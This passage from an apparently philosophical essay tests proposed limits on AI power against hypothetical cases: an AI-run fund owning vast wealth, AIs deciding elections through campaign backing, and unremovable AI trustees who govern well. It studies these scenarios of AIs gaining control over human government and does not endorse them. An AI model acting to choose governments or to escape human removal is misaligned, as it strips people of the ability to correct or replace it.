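| Non-domination | Fair if holdings are spread out | Depends on legal protection | Crossed | Crossed |
| Reversibility | Fair | Depends on what humans can still run | Probably crossed | Crossed |

The lines come closest to giving the same result for the 1% fund. The fund might fail the equal-vote line, but only because its AI has no vote, which is an objection on the AI's behalf. But even a fund this small could become a landlord like Ana's, since 1% of American household wealth is over $1.5 trillion, enough to buy every home in a large city.

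Only the ceiling rules out 70% ownership in itself. The other lines depend much more on whether humans can still tax the owners, enforce tenants' rights and keep essential services going. That emphasis seems right, since a ceiling of 75% would have allowed the same ownership without changing anything about people's lives.

The third case depends on what "deciding" an election means. Donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and a 2018 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had an average persuasive effect of about zero in American general elections. The pension test can be applied here too, by asking whether the other candidate would have won had the AIs backed her instead. If so, the AIs are choosing the government, even though only humans vote. That would deny humans the fair value of their political liberties, and they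 would be unlikely to use their veto against the AIs' wishes. If the campaigns merely gave voters accurate information that changed their minds, this case would be much closer to the second.

The proposed lines conflict most deeply in the fourth case, where the trustees govern. About as many conflict in the third case, but better evidence about campaigns could settle some of that disagreement. In the fourth, everyone can accept that the trustees govern well and still disagree about whether that is enough. The guaranteed minimum is met because people's standard of living is excellent. The ceiling on ownership doesn't apply because the trustees own nothing. The veto lets humans block new constitutional changes but not undo the one they regret. Republican theorists would object that people are living under a master, even if the master is good.

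People who care only about results may still have a reason to want the trustees to be removable. Suppose good trustees have a 1% chance of turning bad each decade, and unremovable ones then stay bad forever. If voters could remove them, a bad government would last one decade, but in 5% of decades voters would mistakenly replace good trustees with a bad government that also lasted one decade. Over a century, people could expect about five years of bad government with unremovable trustees and six with removable ones. Over a thousand years, the figures would be about 370 and 60. Over that longer period, giving up the power to remove trustees would be the better choice only if voters dismissed good ones in more than a third of all decades.
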